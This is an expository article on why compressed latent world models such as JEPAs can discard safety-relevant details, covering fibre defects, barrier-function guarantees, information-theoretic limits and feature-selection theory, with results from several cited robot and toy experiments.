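Other details matter for safety but die down. Water sloshing in a tank on the robot's back, for example, might tip it over on a sharp turn before settling. The hidden quantity stays within limits, so a guarantee is possible, but it can still cause harm. *Latent Safety Filters* illustrates this by holding the visible coordinate at 0.5, with $b = 1$ and $\ell = 0.5$, and varying the decay rate $a$. The hidden coordinate starts between −0.5 and 0.8, and the visible one keeps pushing it towards $0.5/a$. A latent safety score of $1 - z$ is 0.5 at every decay rate, but worst-case true safety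 is 0.1 when $a$ is 0.8, zero when $a$ is 0.5, and negative when $a$ is smaller. The latent model is exact in every case, so surprise is always zero.

A wet floor is one of the details that can produce prediction error through their effects. When the robot slips, its position differs from the predicted one, so an encoder that represents the robot's position doesn't need to represent the water.

Finally, some discarded details never show up in the prediction error. The paper's physical example is a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 metres either side of its centre. The hand-chosen encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed and discards the cart's position and speed. Without friction, neither discarded quantity affects the pole. The researchers simulated two runs with the pole in the same starting position, one with the cart at rest in the centre and the other with the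 cart 1.5 metres out and moving at half a metre per second. The two runs had identical latent states and residuals, but the carts crossed opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

A real cart would hit something at the end of its track, the pole would swing, and prediction error would jump. Friction would probably reveal some of the cart's motion even earlier. A hazard that never registers is therefore mostly an idealisation, but detecting one only at the collision is not much better than never detecting it.

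### Why late effects may not help

Prediction error compares a forecast with what then happened, so it can't appear before a hazard's first visible effect. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the error can be used only after the real image has arrived and the computer has finished the comparison.

Sometimes that leaves enough time. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that enters a slippery zone, where it travels 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. They had trained its world model on 1,500 runs without the zone. The latent prediction error rose sharply when the car entered. Their safety filter then evaluated a wider range of possible latent states, judged safety by the worst of them, and steered the car away from an obstacle. Another filter relied on disagreement among several predictors. The predictors all made the same wrong forecast,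 so their disagreement stayed low and the car crashed.

This test used DreamerV3, a world model that learns to reconstruct its images, so the result is weak evidence about which details a JEPA would keep. But the mechanism should also work with any encoder that keeps the car's position. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and do not offer a formal safety guarantee.

*Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments* (2025) reports the same limitation for a simulated vehicle that learns about the ground from its own motion. The vehicle can adapt only after it has driven onto the new surface, and its control may suffer if the surface changes abruptly. Slipping a metre before detecting ice does little harm on open ground but could cause a fall at the top of a staircase.

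An alarm can prevent harm only if the robot has time to respond between the first visible effect and the point where nobody can undo the harm. In the leak example, which gives 0.6 seconds of warning, a robot that needs half a second to stop could just do so in time if its computer encoded the frame and raised the alarm within a tenth of a second. If the first visible effect is the harm itself, no alarm threshold is low enough to give warning. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy give the example of an opaque bottle that may or may not be full, where the camera shows a spill only once it has happened.

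Cao and Bansal also simulated a robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. A filter that did not adapt to prediction errors intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. Their adaptive filter intervened in time, because the world model's forecasts were already somewhat wrong before the vase began to fall. If a hazard left the forecasts accurate until impact, the filter would have no earlier prediction errors to adapt to.

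Evidence that robot monitors give useful early warnings is also weaker than their scores suggest. In many tests, successful runs stop at success while failed runs continue to a time limit, so a monitor can score well just by waiting. Li and colleagues compared monitors with a clock that uses no sensors and sounds an alarm after a set number of steps. On Push-T, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 97.1%, against 71.2% for a published monitor called FIPER. The clock's advantage disappeared on a measure that penalises late alarms, so FIPER does more than count time. Still, Li and colleagues conclude that monitors have not yet been shown to give useful warning when failure begins. The monitors they audited score embeddings and actions without using a JEPA's prediction error, but tests of latent surprise could have the same flaw.

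### A guarantee with two margins

If the hidden quantities stay within limits, a designer can still guarantee some level of true safety from the latent state, but the guarantee is weaker, partly because of errors in the latent model. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of these errors for barrier functions in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. A barrier function $\phi$ assigns each latent state a safety score, and the controller limits how fast the score may fall, more strictly as it nears zero. Let $\alpha$ be the rate in that limit, $L$ the steepest slope of $\phi$, and $\gamma$ the largest residual in the region of interest. A score that starts above $-L\gamma/\alpha$ then stays above it.

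This guarantee applies to the latent score, and it extends to true safety only where the encoder does not map safe and unsafe states to the same latent state. Lutkus and colleagues address this by counting a latent state as safe only if no unsafe physical state maps to it. In the two-variable system with hidden growth, every latent state has at least one unsafe physical state mapped to it, so none can be certified as safe.

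*Latent Safety Filters* puts a number on the mixing instead. Pick a reference state $x_z$ on each fibre. The fibre defect $D(z)$ is the most by which true safety can drop below its value at the reference, among the states on that fibre that the system can reach:

$$D(z) = \sup_{x}\,\bigl[h(x_z) - h(x)\bigr].$$

If the barrier function does not overstate safety at the reference states, then at every moment

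$$h(x(t)) \;\ge\; \phi(z(t)) - D(z(t)) \;\ge\; -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar D\right),$$

where $\bar D$ is the largest defect on any fibre. In the earlier example with a decay rate of 0.8, the latent score is 0.5 and the defect is 0.4, which leaves a guaranteed safety of 0.1. The right-hand side of the bound is never positive, so by itself it limits how unsafe the system can become. To guarantee actual safety, the designer has to make the controller keep the score above the two margins combined, and check that it is able to.

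Latent surprise carries information only about $\gamma$. The fibre defect can be any size when $\gamma$ is zero, and it is infinite in the two-variable system with hidden growth.

For linear systems, engineers can run a test before they train a controller. They find the directions of motion that the encoder never registers, even indirectly, and check whether safety depends on any that grow. The defect is finite unless safety depends on such a direction, in which case no continuous certificate exists. This holds under some technical conditions, one of which excludes hidden directions that neither grow nor shrink by themselves. The cart's position on its frictionless track is one of these excluded directions, so the researchers had to treat it separately.

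The paper also estimates both margins for trained encoders. The researchers trained 60 small networks to compress the four numbers that describe the cart and pole into two numbers. They trained half of them with an extra loss that rewarded keeping the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. They then checked whether the estimated margins left any range of latent states in which the bound would imply safety.

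| | Plain encoders | Encoders trained to keep cart position |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-model error, range | 0.23 to 2.27 | 0.38 to 3.49 |
| Latent-model error, mean | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Estimated fibre defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a useful bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Model error did not distinguish the encoders with a useful bound from those without one. Its ranges for the two groups overlapped, and if anything it was higher for the encoders with a useful bound, whereas the ranges of estimated defects did not overlap. In the worst cases, the plain encoders gave nearly the same latent state to a cart near the centre of the track and one about 1.5 metres away.

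The researchers left out one plain encoder because its controller drove the cart off the track. The other 59 controllers all kept it on, so the table shows which encoders could support a guarantee, not which controllers behaved safely. The count of 29 out of 30 also depends on the rate $\alpha$, which was set to 4. At a rate of 1, only three of those encoders had a useful bound, and the plain ones had none at any rate tested. Because the estimates come from a sample of states, the researchers offer them as a diagnosis, not a certificate.

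### How often does this happen?

The impossibility result proves that such a system exists, but not how often a trained encoder produces one. It requires a coordinate that is exactly hidden, and most learned encoders probably retain a little information about every coordinate. The paper's general analysis also assumes a smooth, memoryless encoder whose input is the physical state itself, and a controller that receives only the latent state. The theorem would therefore not cover a wheel-slip sensor wired directly to the robot's brakes. Extending the analysis to recurrent encoders remains an open problem, and the learned encoders in the paper's experiments received exact positions and speeds, where a JEPA would receive images.

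Training may be able to produce the dangerous case. Toso, LeCun and colleagues prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) that, for some linear systems, a JEPA's prediction loss and SIGReg can both reach their minimum while the encoder discards every unstable direction.

Mootz and colleagues measured how one JEPA world model represents a hazard. A ball rolls through a simulated maze in which a block appears at a random position, clearly visible to the camera. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same push causes a collision in one scene and is safe in the other. The two latent states in a pair were typically about 80,000 times closer than those of unrelated scenes. A safety filter trained on the latent states classified both scenes the same way in every pair, rejecting the push in 484 pairs and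 allowing it in 116.

The researchers had calibrated this filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions. It accepted 1.8% of all hazardous actions in the test data but 15.3% of those where the block caused the hazard, so checking only the overall rate would not have revealed the problem.

This result comes from one training run in one maze. The researchers constructed the pairs, so 600 out of 600 describes what this encoder ignores, not how often a robot would meet such a scene. They did not measure surprise, but it would presumably rise when the ball bounced off the block, because the encoder also receives the ball's position and velocity.

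## Must a compressed model lose something that matters later?

The maze model that Mootz and colleagues tested did not account for a block that was plainly visible in the camera frame. Information theory shows that compression makes such losses inevitable only when the latent state is too small for what it has to predict. LeWM's encoder reduces a whole frame to 192 numbers, but that alone does not mean it must leave out something that will matter later. Even when the latent state is too small, the theory does not identify what will be lost.

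### Relevant to what?

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits it takes to record its value, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used these quantities to define a good summary. The older theory of lossy compression asks an engineer to decide first how bad each kind of error is. They objected that an arbitrary decision here amounts to an arbitrary choice of features. Their method asks instead for a second variable $Y$ that the summary should be informative about. For a speech recording, $Y$ could be the words or the identity of the speaker, and the two call for different summaries. With $Z$ for the summary of $X$, the method minimises

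$$I(Z;X) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The first term measures how much information the summary retains about the input, and the second measures how much it retains about $Y$. The parameter $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At $\beta = 0$ the best summary gives every input the same code, which in an encoder would be total collapse. As $\beta$ grows, the summary keeps finer detail. Merging two inputs loses little information about $Y$ if they lead to nearly the same probabilities for $Y$.

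For a world model, the natural choice of $Y$ is the future. Bialek and Tishby, in *Predictive Information*, measure how much there is to keep. If $S(T)$ is the entropy of a stretch of observations of length $T$, the mutual information between one such stretch and the next is

$$I_{\text{pred}}(T) = 2S(T) - S(2T).$$

Any part of the entropy that grows in proportion to $T$ cancels out. The share of the past that helps to predict the future therefore shrinks towards zero as the stretch gets longer, which supports LeCun's case for ignoring leaves and ripples. But Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby show in *Predictability, complexity and learning* that the absolute amount still grows logarithmically when longer observation allows an increasingly precise estimate of a fixed set of parameters.

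*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) interprets JEPA training as an information bottleneck, because lowering a probabilistic version of the prediction loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between present and future latent states. But in Tishby and colleagues' bottleneck, the target $Y$ comes from outside the summary $Z$, whereas a JEPA's encoder produces both. The prediction loss therefore doesn't penalize the encoder for dropping a detail from every frame.

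### What no later step can restore

Let $H$ be a hazard that is either present or absent, $X$ the camera frames, $Z$ the latent states and $S$ any score computed from them. Then

$$I(H;S) \le I(H;Z) \le I(H;X).$$

This is the data-processing inequality, which *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) states for the information bottleneck. Processing can preserve or destroy information about the hazard but can't create it. In the extreme case from the previous section, where wet and dry floors always share latent states, $I(H;Z)$ is zero, so no score contains any information about the hazard.

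The inequality also applies when the encoder loses only some of the information. Suppose half of all corridors are wet, so wetness has an entropy of 1 bit, and the latent states carry 0.2 bits about it. Any alarm built on those states must then be wrong in at least 24% of corridors, however good the classifier. Latent surprise may do much worse than this because it reduces a whole vector to one number.

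The inequality applies to latent surprise only if $Z$ includes the whole sequence of latent states and the robot's actions, because a later slip can reveal the water.

### When compression costs nothing

Suppose each frame from a simplified corridor shows four things. A screen on the wall displays one of 1,024 pictures, drawn at random every frame (10 bits). A trolley moves one place per frame around a loop of four places (2 bits). A lamp is red or green at random (1 bit), and a door is shut if the lamp was red one frame earlier (1 bit). The frame has an entropy of 14 bits, but neither the screen nor the door helps predict later frames. The trolley's place and the lamp's colour, which take 3 bits, predict the future as well as the entire history does.

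*Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) generalises this idea by assigning two histories to the same causal state if both give the same probabilities for every possible future. Its theorems, which *Computational Mechanics* treats in full, establish that causal states predict as well as complete histories, and that any other states that predict equally well have at least as much entropy. An encoder must therefore lose some information about the future if its capacity is below the entropy of the causal states, but need not otherwise.

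In the corridor, the threshold is 3 bits. An encoder that can store 3 bits can discard the other 11 without making the future harder to predict. An encoder limited to 2 bits could keep the trolley's place and drop the lamp, or keep the lamp and half of the information about the trolley. The theorem implies that some of this information must be lost, but it doesn't determine which.

The capacity an encoder needs can exceed the predictive information it keeps. If the door shuts after 90% of red frames and 10% of green ones, the lamp's colour provides only 0.53 bits about the door, but recording the colour takes a full bit. In a companion note, *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (2000), Shalizi and Crutchfield link this to the bottleneck objective. When the output depends only on the current input, the objective's solution as $\beta$ goes to infinity is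 the set of causal states. At any finite $\beta$, the solution generally loses some predictive information, at a rate of $1/\beta$ bits for each bit of storage saved.

A smaller state may be enough if the model only has to predict a limited stretch of the future. If the door shut 100 frames after the lamp turned red, an encoder that supported forecasts of only the next ten frames could ignore the lamp's current colour without making those forecasts worse. The theorems also exclude histories with zero probability, because mishandling them doesn't affect the predictions. A hazard that never occurs in the training recordings has zero probability during training, so mishandling it doesn't affect the predictions made then.

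An engineer could hardly calculate the threshold for a real corridor. The theorems cover processes with discrete values, discrete time steps and unchanging statistics, although Shalizi and Crutchfield expect many of them to extend to continuous quantities. Stored as 32-bit numbers, 192 coordinates can hold 6,144 bits, and a flag for a wet floor needs only one. An encoder that omits the flag therefore probably does so because keeping it would do little to lower the training loss, not because it lacks room.

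### Why a rare hazard is cheap to ignore

If a yes-or-no hazard is present in one frame in 1,000, its entropy is

$$-0.001\log_2 0.001 - 0.999\log_2 0.999 \approx 0.0114 \text{ bits per frame}.$$

No encoder can gain more than that, on average, by recording it. When the hazard does appear, its appearance carries about 10 bits of information, but the average spreads this over 999 ordinary frames. The training loss is an average too. If ignoring the hazard adds 2 to the squared prediction error whenever it is present, rarity has these effects:

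| Frames with the hazard | Most information per frame | Added to the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.469 bits | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0808 bits | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0114 bits | 0.002 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 bits | 0.0002 |

Encoding a wallpaper feature that lowers the error by 0.01 in every frame reduces this loss five times as much as encoding a hazard that appears in one frame in 1,000. Unless the error in the hazardous frames is enormous, its size hardly affects the comparison, and neither does whether anyone is hurt in those frames.

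In the information bottleneck, rarity alone is not a reason to drop a feature, because a rare feature also takes few bits to store. If wetness fully determined some future event, recording it would use 0.0114 bits and provide 0.0114 bits about that event, which is worthwhile for any $\beta$ above 1. Harm is usually less certain. If the robot slips on one wet floor in ten and never on a dry one, wetness provides only about 0.0010 bits about slipping, and recording it is worthwhile only if $\beta$ is above roughly 11. A rare hazard is therefore easier to lose if it seldom causes harm.

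A low average error can hide such a loss. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, used a simulated 8-by-8 grid in which an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained a model on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its predictions of whether the agent was carrying the key were accurate on average, with a mean squared error of 0.070. But at the moment of pickup, when the correct value was 1, the model predicted 0.19. The planner therefore treated the door as impossible to open, and the agent never reached the goal. The agent reached it 97% of the time with other models that had a similar total error.

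Giving pickups and door openings more weight during training cut the error on these events to about a third. The success rate was 79%, compared with 75% for ordinary training on the same amount of more varied data. This difference is well within the spread between runs.

### The same error, harmless in one task and dangerous in another

The grid experiment was mainly a test of whether total prediction error indicates how well a model supports decisions. Twelve numbers describe the world. Six of them matter for reaching the goal, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are distractions, such as a colour and a randomly moving object. Wang and colleagues define decision-relevant prediction error as

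$$\mathrm{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\right],$$

where $\hat s_{t,j}$ is the prediction for number $j$ after $t$ steps, $s_{t,j}$ is its true value, and $w_j$ is a weight. The weight reflects how much a change in that number alone would alter the best achievable result, and it is zero for the distractions.

Of the 55 models compared, 48 were copies of the true rules with noise added to chosen numbers. Across all 55, the rank correlation with planning success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error. Two models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The first had noise only on the distractions and succeeded 97% of the time. The second had most of its noise on the numbers that mattered and succeeded 37% of the time. Noise on those numbers also did more damage when the planner looked further ahead.

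Wang and colleagues then changed the task so that the colour, previously a distraction, determined which of two goals was safe. Entering the other goal counted as a disaster. The success rate of a model with noise on the colour fell from 97% in the original task to 82%, and in some runs the agent entered the unsafe goal. A model with noise on a different distraction stayed at 97%, even though its total error was slightly higher. An encoder that had dropped the colour would have looked adequate until the task changed.

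The study has no encoder or camera images, and its planner uses only the numbers that matter, which guarantees that errors on the distractions are harmless. Most of the correlation comes from the artificially noisy models. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven models that learned from data. An attempt to estimate the weights from data also failed, so the measure works only if someone can already specify what is relevant.

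Kim states as a proposition that a latent state can be sufficient for predicting observations but not for choosing actions. For example, the corridor robot may pass a warning sign once and never see it again. If the sign has no effect on any later image, a state can leave it out and still predict every later image perfectly, even though the sign bears on whether the robot should go on.

Kim adds that, without further assumptions, observing what happened does not establish what would have happened under other actions. If the robots in the training recordings always stopped at a red lamp, stopping explains everything that followed. Because no robot ever drove on, the recordings contain no evidence connecting red with danger.

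### The case for compression

Keeping everything also has drawbacks. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on planning error for a JEPA that guards against collapse differently from LeWM. The bound has two main parts. One comes from structure that the latent state is too small to hold, and it shrinks as dimensions are added. The other comes from limited training data, and it typically grows with the number of dimensions. Predicting the raw input is the extreme case, where nothing is discarded and the model has the most to learn. Cui and colleagues accept that compression may discard information relevant to actions, but argue that a latent state of moderate size can be the better compromise.

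In one experiment, a simulated point had to reach a target. The observations mixed useful features with irrelevant ones and random noise. Predicting latent states and predicting observations worked about equally well on short tasks. With more noise and about 25 planning steps, the success rate fell much further for the model that predicted observations than for the one that predicted latent states.

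Huang's experiment shows more directly what each kind of model keeps. A four-number signal rotates steadily, and a distractor drifts at random. The observations mix the two into 20 numbers, which each model compresses to four. The scores below are the share of the signal's variation that a linear readout recovered on test data:

| Model | No distractor | Strongest distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder that rebuilds the current observation | 1.00 | 0.50 |
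| Model that predicts the next observation | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| JEPA | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Huang's theoretical argument, much like LeCun's, is that a JEPA may discard anything unrelated to the future. But this distractor is related to the future, since it keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next. The JEPA probably favoured the signal because its rotation was even easier to predict, not because it was useful. If the hazard had been the drifting quantity, the same bias would have made the JEPA more likely to discard it.

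Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, prove for linear models that joint embedding works better than reconstruction when the irrelevant features are large, and worse when they are small. These models learn from altered copies of the same input, and if the alterations don't resemble the irrelevant features closely enough, more data will not correct the problem. The proof takes as given which features are important and which are noise. Deciding this is the hard part for a safety engineer, since altering the brightness of training images, for instance, could teach an encoder to ignore the gloss of a wet floor.

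A stronger reply is that, under some conditions, a JEPA loses nothing at all. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider a world with $N$ hidden variables, such as positions and angles. The variables are independent and Gaussian, and each changes according to

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the same for all of them. The encoder has exactly $N$ outputs. It learns to give successive observations similar latent states while keeping the overall distribution Gaussian, as SIGReg does. They prove that the best encoder recovers the true variables up to a rotation or reflection. Since both are reversible, no two physical states share a latent state.

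The proof works because distorting the variables makes successive latent states less alike. If a linear function of a variable has a correlation of $\rho$ from one step to the next, a purely quadratic function has a correlation of $\rho^2$ and a cubic one has $\rho^3$. With $\rho = 0.9$, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so the encoder does best by keeping each variable undistorted. In simulations that met the conditions, linear readouts recovered more than 99.9% of the variation with up to 2,048 variables.

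Hazards often violate these conditions. For example, the color of a lamp that is either red or green does not follow a Gaussian distribution, and Klindt and colleagues prove that within their class of worlds, only Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery. A non-Gaussian variable may still be recoverable in a distorted form.

They also trained encoders on images of a simulated two-jointed arm. When the joint angles were drawn to fit the theory, recovery reached 95%. When the images came from recordings of an arm pursuing goals, the joint angles never explained more than half of the variation in the latent states. With paired frames one step apart, a linear readout recovered 71% of the variation in one joint's angle and none of the variation in the other's. With frames eight steps apart, it recovered about 80% for both joints.

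In another of their experiments, the encoder had fewer than eight outputs to represent eight true variables. It recovered as many variables as it had outputs and lost most of the information about the rest. An engineer can look for this shortage without knowing the true variables, because the latent states varied equally in all available directions until there were more outputs than variables. Klindt and colleagues leave open which variables an encoder keeps when it can't keep them all.

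## Which features does the training objective keep?

Most explanations of what an encoder keeps treat each feature separately, and imply that features survive if they change slowly or are easy to predict. A newer theory, from October 2026, compares whole sets of features, because an unpredictable feature may still help predict others. The difference matters for hazards, since many appear without warning.

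### Slow features

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, trained JEPAs on short videos of a dot moving over background noise, with the dot's movement supplied as the action. The latent states kept the dot's position when the noise changed in every frame. They lost it when the noise stayed the same throughout a video and differed only between videos, even with training settings tuned for each noise level. A model that reconstructed its input kept the dot in both cases unless the noise was very bright.

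The paper explains the failure by showing that the encoder can reach zero training loss without representing the dot. If the encoder copies the fixed noise into the latent state and ignores the dot, every frame of a video has the same latent state, so a predictor that repeats its input makes no error. The latent states still differ between videos, which satisfies VICReg's variance penalty, and the noise values are independent of one another, which satisfies its covariance penalty.

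When the encoder has few latent coordinates, it gets the lowest loss by using them for the features that change most slowly. If a regulariser gives each coordinate a variance of 1, and the coordinate's values in successive frames have a correlation of $\rho$, the best linear forecast from its previous value has a mean squared error of $1-\rho^2$. A slow change in lighting with $\rho = 0.99$ therefore adds about 0.02 to the loss, a fast-moving object with $\rho = 0.5$ adds 0.75, and a feature that varies independently from frame to frame adds 1.

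Another of the paper's experiments had three dots and no noise. The action moved one dot, another moved at random, and the last stayed still during each video but was in a different place in the next one. The table gives the typical error in the position that a linear readout recovered, in a square with sides of length 1:

| Model | Dot moved by the action | Dot moving at random | Stationary dot |
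|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with a contrastive loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Model that reconstructs its input | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

The JEPA with VICReg located the action-controlled dot less accurately than an untrained network did. The dot was predictable, though, because its position and the action together determined where it went next. Training favored the slower feature in this case, so slowness and predictability are not quite the same.

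Sobal and colleagues suggest that a JEPA trained on dash-cam videos might encode the clouds instead of the behaviour of other road users. Their evidence came only from toy videos, but a similar bias has since appeared in models trained on robot recordings. Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, used 245 hours of such recordings to train models that predict both future latent states and the robot's actions. They measured how much of the variation in the latent states came from change over time within a clip. This share shrank quickly during training, although the effective rank, at about 77, gave no sign of collapse. Anti-collapse penalties do not prevent this, because static content alone can satisfy them.

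The success rate on simulated tasks with altered scenes rose from 30.4% to 36.9% when the training loss gave changes over time twice the weight of constant content and left out nearly static patches. The original model still kept some information about motion. A linear readout from its latent states explained 76% of the variation in the robot hand's velocity in those scenes, compared with 78% after both adjustments to the loss. Learning to predict the robot's actions probably helped the model keep this information.

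A larger latent state does not necessarily stop the encoder from discarding important detail. Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *MotionJEPA* that LeWM, with its default settings, lost the ball from its latent state in the video game Pong, even though that state had 192 coordinates and the game has only six state variables.

### A cue that changes at random

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested a feature that is easy to see and determines the right action, but is impossible to predict. In each 12×12-pixel image, a small patch in one corner shows one of two values, chosen at random in every frame, while the motion of wave patterns in the background is fully predictable. An agent earns a reward if its action matches the patch, but the ordinary JEPA loss does not include the reward.

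A linear classifier identified the patch from the JEPA's latent states 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. Three variants that also used the agent's actions reached 52%. Adding either reconstruction or a training signal from reward labels raised accuracy to 100%. The models that lost the patch had effective ranks between 38 and 42, so collapse was not the cause. A shortage of space does not fully explain the loss either, since enlarging the latent state from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised accuracy only to 56%. Reward labels on 2% of the transitions raised it to 77%, and labels on 5% raised it to 100%.

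Pendharkar also varied how predictable the patch was without changing its link to the reward. In a second set of images, the JEPA kept the patch perfectly when its value never changed, but much less reliably, at 61%, when the value was random. Unpredictability cannot fully explain the loss, however. In one version the patch responded to the agent's actions, so a JEPA that received those actions could have predicted it, yet the classifier's accuracy was still only 51%. These results come from tiny synthetic images, and Pendharkar makes no claim about how often such losses occur with natural data.

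Even if the encoder had kept the patch, latent prediction error would not have detected it well. If the encoder represents the patch's two values as −1 and 1, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 0, so the error is the same size for either value. A monitor could still read the value from the latent state with a classifier.

Some theory supports the view that training keeps or discards each feature individually. In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues analysed simplified linear networks and found that JEPAs favour features with high regression coefficients, roughly those with the most influence on the forecast. Such analyses often assume that features evolve independently, so that the present value of one carries no information about the future of another.

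### Choosing a set of features

That assumption fails for a traffic light, whose next colour may be unpredictable but whose present colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off. In October 2026, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg proposed in *Predictive Closure* that training selects features as a set.

Let $S$ be a set of features and $Y_t(S)$ their values at time $t$. If the latent states exactly match the distribution that a regulariser such as SIGReg aims for, their entropy is fixed, so the encoder has a fixed number of bits to fill. A set is feasible if some encoder can represent all its features and their joint entropy equals that number. Under ideal training, the encoder then represents a set

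$$S^* \in \underset{S\ \text{feasible}}{\arg\max}\; I\bigl(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\bigr).$$

The training objective keeps the feasible set of features with the most predictive information, meaning the set whose present values give the most information about its own next values. Levy and colleagues call this set the predictive closure.

The proof links the prediction loss to information. The mutual information between successive latent states equals the entropy of the next state minus the uncertainty that remains once the current state is known. The regulariser fixes the entropy. If the prediction errors are Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $k$ directions, the remaining uncertainty is

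$$\frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$$

plus a constant, and the expected squared error is $k\sigma^2$. Both grow with $\sigma^2$, so the encoder with the lowest prediction error also has the most predictive information. Without the Gaussian assumption, lowering the error only raises a lower bound on that information.

To see which features help, write $X_t$ for the whole observation and $H_0$ for the fixed entropy. For any feasible set,

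$$I(Y_t;Y_{t+1}) = H_0 - \underbrace{H(Y_{t+1}\mid X_t)}_{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}} - \underbrace{I(X_t;Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t)}_{\text{predictive leakage}}.$$

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about a feature set's next values that remains even given the whole image. Predictive leakage is the information about those next values that is in the image but not in the set's present values. The best set minimizes their sum.

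If features evolve independently and have equal entropy, this amounts to ranking them one at a time, so the theory agrees with the earlier results. A fixed background adds nothing to the sum, while Pendharkar's random patch adds its full entropy. How slow a feature is depends on the time between predictions, so a cloud that hardly moves between two video frames may be hard to predict an hour ahead.

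### The traffic light in bits

Suppose an encoder represents a street scene in exactly 2 bits. A traffic light turns red or green at random at each step, and a cyclist rides if the light was green one step earlier and stops if it was red. A shop screen flickers at random between two pictures. Other details, such as whether a door is blue or white, stay the same throughout a recording but differ between recordings. Each feature takes 1 bit.

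| Features kept | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist and light | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyclist and screen | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Light and screen | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cyclist and one fixed detail | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two fixed details | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The light and the screen are equally unpredictable, so ranking features individually would place them level. But if the encoder also keeps the cyclist, the light is the better choice, because its current colour reveals the cyclist's next move and so removes 1 bit of leakage. Levy and colleagues call this cross-subsidization.

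The table also shows that this help is limited. The light's present colour can carry at most 1 bit about other features, so at best it offsets the 1 bit of uncertainty about its own next colour. A fixed detail of the same size has no such uncertainty. According to the formula, a light that changes at random can therefore tie with that fixed detail but never beat it, and a real street has many fixed details. Real traffic lights have an advantage over the random light because they stay one colour for many video frames, which makes them slow features.

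### Hazards with no recorded consequence

The encoder has less reason to keep the lamp outside the X-ray room than to keep the traffic light. If the lamp switches between green and red at random, and nothing else the encoder represents depends on its colour, then encoding the colour adds uncertainty without making anything else easier to predict. As with the flickering screen, the encoder should drop the lamp whenever something more predictable can take its place.

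A consequence of the lamp can help keep the lamp in the representation only if it occurs in the training recordings and affects something the encoder represents. If a red lamp makes a door close but the encoder does not represent the door, the door's closing does not help keep the lamp. With one-step prediction, the effect must also begin by the next step.

Careful driving could weaken the lamp's case further. If the robots in the recordings always stopped at a red lamp, the command to stop would already account for what followed, and a model such as LeWM receives that command. In the theory, supplying the predictor with side information $U_t$ changes the leakage to

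$$I(X_t;Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t,U_t),$$

so a feature gets no credit for what the action already reveals. The lamp would do better in a corridor where people waited at red, provided the encoder represented the people.

A wet floor differs because it usually stays wet throughout a short recording, so it adds little or no uncertainty and the slow-feature bias doesn't penalise it. But the formula doesn't favour wetness over the many other details that stay fixed, such as the colour of the walls. If wet floors are rare, wetness also contributes very little to the required entropy.

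### Tests on picture collages

To test the theory, Levy and colleagues trained JEPAs on sequences of collages made from small photographs. They limited the latent state to three numbers so that it could not hold every feature, then trained classifiers to recognise the features from it. Guessing would give each classifier 50% accuracy.

One collage contained two photographs and a small light. At each step, a new photograph replaced one of the two. With probability $q$ the light determined which one, and otherwise the choice was random. The light changed at random in every frame, and each photograph had a 50% chance of staying whatever $q$ was. Raising $q$ therefore made the light more useful without making it more predictable. As the theory predicts, the classifier became better at reading the light as $q$ increased.

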